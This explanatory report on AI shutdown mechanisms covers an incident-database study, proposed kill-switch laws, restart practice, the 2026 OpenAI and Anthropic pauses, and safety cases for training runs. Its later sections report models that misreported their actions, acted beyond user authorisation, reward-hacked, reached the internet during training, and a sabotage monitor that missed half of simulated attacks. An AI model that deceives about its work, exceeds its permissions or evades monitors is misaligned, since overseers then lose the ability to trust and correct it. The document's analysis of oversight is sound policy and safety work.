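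Perez tried to measure whether technology or authority is usually missing, using 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, which Hoffmann also studied. Two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, separately classified every case according to fixed instructions. Perez settled their disagreements by rules he set in advance, and he personally decided cases involving agents or physical harm. He excluded 187 cases in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

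| What happened | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Something stopped the system | 241 |
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 |
| The means existed, but nobody had the legal authority to use it or to order its use | 506 |
| The technology for a stop did not exist | 126 |

The last three rows add up to 972 incidents, or 80%, in which no stop occurred. Perez counts only stops that interrupt a harm, so these incidents can include systems that were withdrawn afterwards. In 2016, for instance, a security robot in a Californian shopping mall hit a small child and resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but the case still counts as "no stop".

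"No usable stop" covers only the 632 incidents in the last two rows, or 52% of the total. Financial Express wrongly applied the phrase to the full 80%, which includes 340 cases where somebody could have acted.

Perez's main claim is that legal authority was missing in 506 of those 632 cases, also 80%. One example is COMPAS, software that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Researchers and journalists documented its errors and racial skew, but neither the courts that heard challenges nor anyone else halted it.

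The claim is weaker than the percentage suggests. The two models agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60% of cases, and Perez has no figure for how often they agreed that the gap was legal rather than technical. He also decided in advance to classify deepfakes and similar material spread through online platforms as legal gaps, although he accepts that reliable screening of such material isn't technically possible. If 190 of the 506 cases were reclassified as technical, legal gaps would no longer be the majority.

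The result is the reverse for AI agents. Of the 35 agentic systems with no usable stop, 30 lacked the technology and five lacked the legal authority. Most of those 30 were vehicles and robots, and only six were software agents. Perez's figures are therefore reasonable evidence about deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring, but weak evidence about an assistant that sends email.

The laws themselves are better evidence of a legal gap. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping an AI system. Only three of the seven apply to a system already running. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but gives no public authority the power to use it.

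### Proposed shutdown laws

Two members of the US House of Representatives, one from each party, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. It would require the largest developers to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular pattern of use, and shut the system down. After certain incidents, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps. The company would also have to preserve the model and its records, which no other American proposal in Perez's survey requires. The bill doesn't cover the servers, processors or power supply, or specify the order of the steps. In early October it was still before a House subcommittee.

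The Senate's rival AI Emergency Button Act, which Rand Paul blocked in September, contains no such power.

On 18 September, Governor Newsom of California issued an executive order that called for recommendations on emergency shutdowns and continuing independent checks that they work, but did not itself create a shutdown mechanism. Five days later, his office named four experts to advise the state. According to UA.News, the state's November recommendations included emergency shutdowns of dangerous models but were still not law late that month.

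Officials use powers designed for other purposes. The June order against Anthropic relied on export controls. In September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development until third parties had approved its guardrails, according to thezvi.

### The case against a central switch

A developer's switch can't shut down copies of a model that other people have downloaded, so these laws would do little about open-weight models. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jason Rebholz, who runs the security company Evoke, says a universal switch is "near impossible to implement today" and compares it to shutting down the internet. He advises companies to control their own agents and keep other people's out.

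Special chips could make it possible to shut down some downloaded models. Axios describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, for AI chips that work only with a valid authorisation. If a regulator withheld the authorisation, a model would stop on those chips no matter who was running it. Countries would have to agree to build the mechanism into every advanced chip, and it would not affect older chips.

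Such a switch would also be an attractive target. Anyone who stole the authorisation keys could turn off thousands of services at once, including some that hospitals rely on. A government could use the same keys to punish a company it disliked or shut down a service before an election. An AI agent that can break into other systems might attack the switch.

The June order shows how hard it can be to judge whether officials are using such a power properly. The government cited a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards but published no specific finding about national security. Anthropic argued that the method was narrow and already known, and that other public models had similar abilities. Users lost the service without seeing enough evidence to decide who was right.

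Legislators could require two separate bodies to approve a central stop, make the order expire after three days unless a judge renews it, and require the reasons to be published. These rules would make abuse harder but would also slow a justified stop. The delay matters less if each company can already stop its own agents immediately, because the central power is then needed only for companies that refuse. SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

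### Starting again

Restarting the example assistant's email tool could cause the harm that the stop prevented. The engineer froze 400 fake emails, which will go out when she turns the tool back on unless somebody deletes them first. The attackers' instructions may also remain in the assistant's memory. Gulf News recommends that companies decide in advance who can approve a restart, and that staff check unfinished transactions, correct records and look for scheduled work before it happens. The head of the email tool should have no more say in the restart than in the stop.

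Approval to restart should depend on evidence that the company has removed the cause of the shutdown. In July, OpenAI's agents had a new message board a day after the company resumed testing with the repaired service. A drill in which agents tried to contact each other and failed would have been a better test than whether the service was working again.

Companies often restart in stages, beginning with a small share of users, but a short first stage can be falsely reassuring. Suppose the fault affects ten in every million sessions, and the assistant has a million sessions a day. If the company restores the assistant for 1% of sessions, it should expect one case every ten days. A day without a case is about 90% likely even if nobody has fixed anything. The company would need about 30 days without a case at 1%, or three at 10%, to be 95% confident that the fault has become rarer, assuming that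 monitoring catches every case.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped important work in 2026, but for different reasons and on different terms.

| What stopped | Trigger | Length | What had to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A government order that cited a way round the safeguards | 12 June to 1 July, with access returning in stages | Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the method |
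| Internal use of an OpenAI model built for long tasks | New kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed | Until OpenAI restored limited access, by 20 July | New tests, monitoring of whole tasks, and more control for users |
| OpenAI's training of its latest models for release | The Hugging Face breach, and signs that the coming Astra model had critical hacking abilities | Two weeks in August, and until 28 August for the largest planned run | Stronger monitoring, alignment and containment |
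| Training, testing and tool use for OpenAI's most capable models | An agent in training reached a public chatbot | From September, with no end date | OpenAI must be confident that it has added enough safeguards |
| The release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | More deception, and actions beyond what users had authorised | Permanent for this version | Further training of the same base model |

The details of the two earlier OpenAI pauses come from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) and *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and from its later post *Path to Astra* (2026). The condition for ending the September pause comes from the Associated Press article *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), which also links the pause to earlier incidents.

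It is unclear whether the September pause has ended. Only OpenAI can judge whether the condition it set has been met, and outsiders can't tell from its products whether it has restarted an internal training run. The pause also never covered all of OpenAI's training. It did not affect GPT-6.1 Astra, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes, and OpenAI hoped to use Astra's base model for more reinforcement learning.

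In the same report, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that model was shelved because it was not always honest about what it had done. She said it also went ahead without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business. Shelving a model that fails its tests should be routine, and OpenAI made this decision before the public had used the model.

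Anthropic's voluntary pauses were even harder to observe. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, the company disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Perez notes that the post also revealed two earlier interruptions that Anthropic had not announced at the time. In February it had reversed part of Mythos Preview's training after finding reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores in ways its designers didn't intend. In April it had frozen some training environments.

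Of these restarts, the return of Fable 5 had the easiest condition to check, because a tester could try the known method and see whether the filter blocked it. The condition was also narrow, since a filter that stops one method may miss another. OpenAI's condition, that it be "confident that it has enough safeguards", covers more dangers, but nobody outside the company can tell when it has met it.

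### Safety cases for training

After the September incident, OpenAI proposed a more demanding standard for frontier training runs. Before a run goes ahead, it wants to prepare something close to a safety case, with evidence that the risks are acceptable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that companies in safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, usually to show that a system is safe enough to deploy. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers use them for training as well. An agent with tools can do harm during training if it finds a way onto the internet, so waiting until release to assess the risks would be too late.

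According to thezvi's summary, OpenAI's documentation would cover how the company trains and tests the model for good behaviour, contains it, and monitors the run. Staff would have a way to record dissent, which the summary groups with pre-mortems. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would approve the run, and the company would need to be able to pause it or return to an earlier version. OpenAI would also describe the remaining risks, investigate incidents and publish what it learned.

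OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says new capabilities make it difficult to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The proposal is therefore a goal with some initial guidelines, and no regulator enforces it. Thezvi thinks the proposal would be a large improvement if OpenAI carried it out in full, but doubts it would be enough for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also like the board and technical staff to be able to veto a run. This would help because all three proposed approvers are senior people at a company that loses money when training stops.

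Outsiders with access to OpenAI's records could check some parts of such a case. An evaluator working inside the company could confirm that the three approvals came before the run began, read the dissents, measure how long staff took to respond to alerts, and order a stand-down drill without warning.

Claims about monitoring need tests with planted misbehaviour. Anthropic published results from such tests of the system it uses to watch for sabotage by its models. Axios reports that the system missed 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. Running the same monitor again would probably not catch those 20, so a safety case would need a different kind of safeguard against them. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed.

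An evaluator could easily check whether OpenAI's September pause is over by looking at which models are running on its processors. She would find it much harder to verify that a model will behave the same way when it doesn't appear to be under test.
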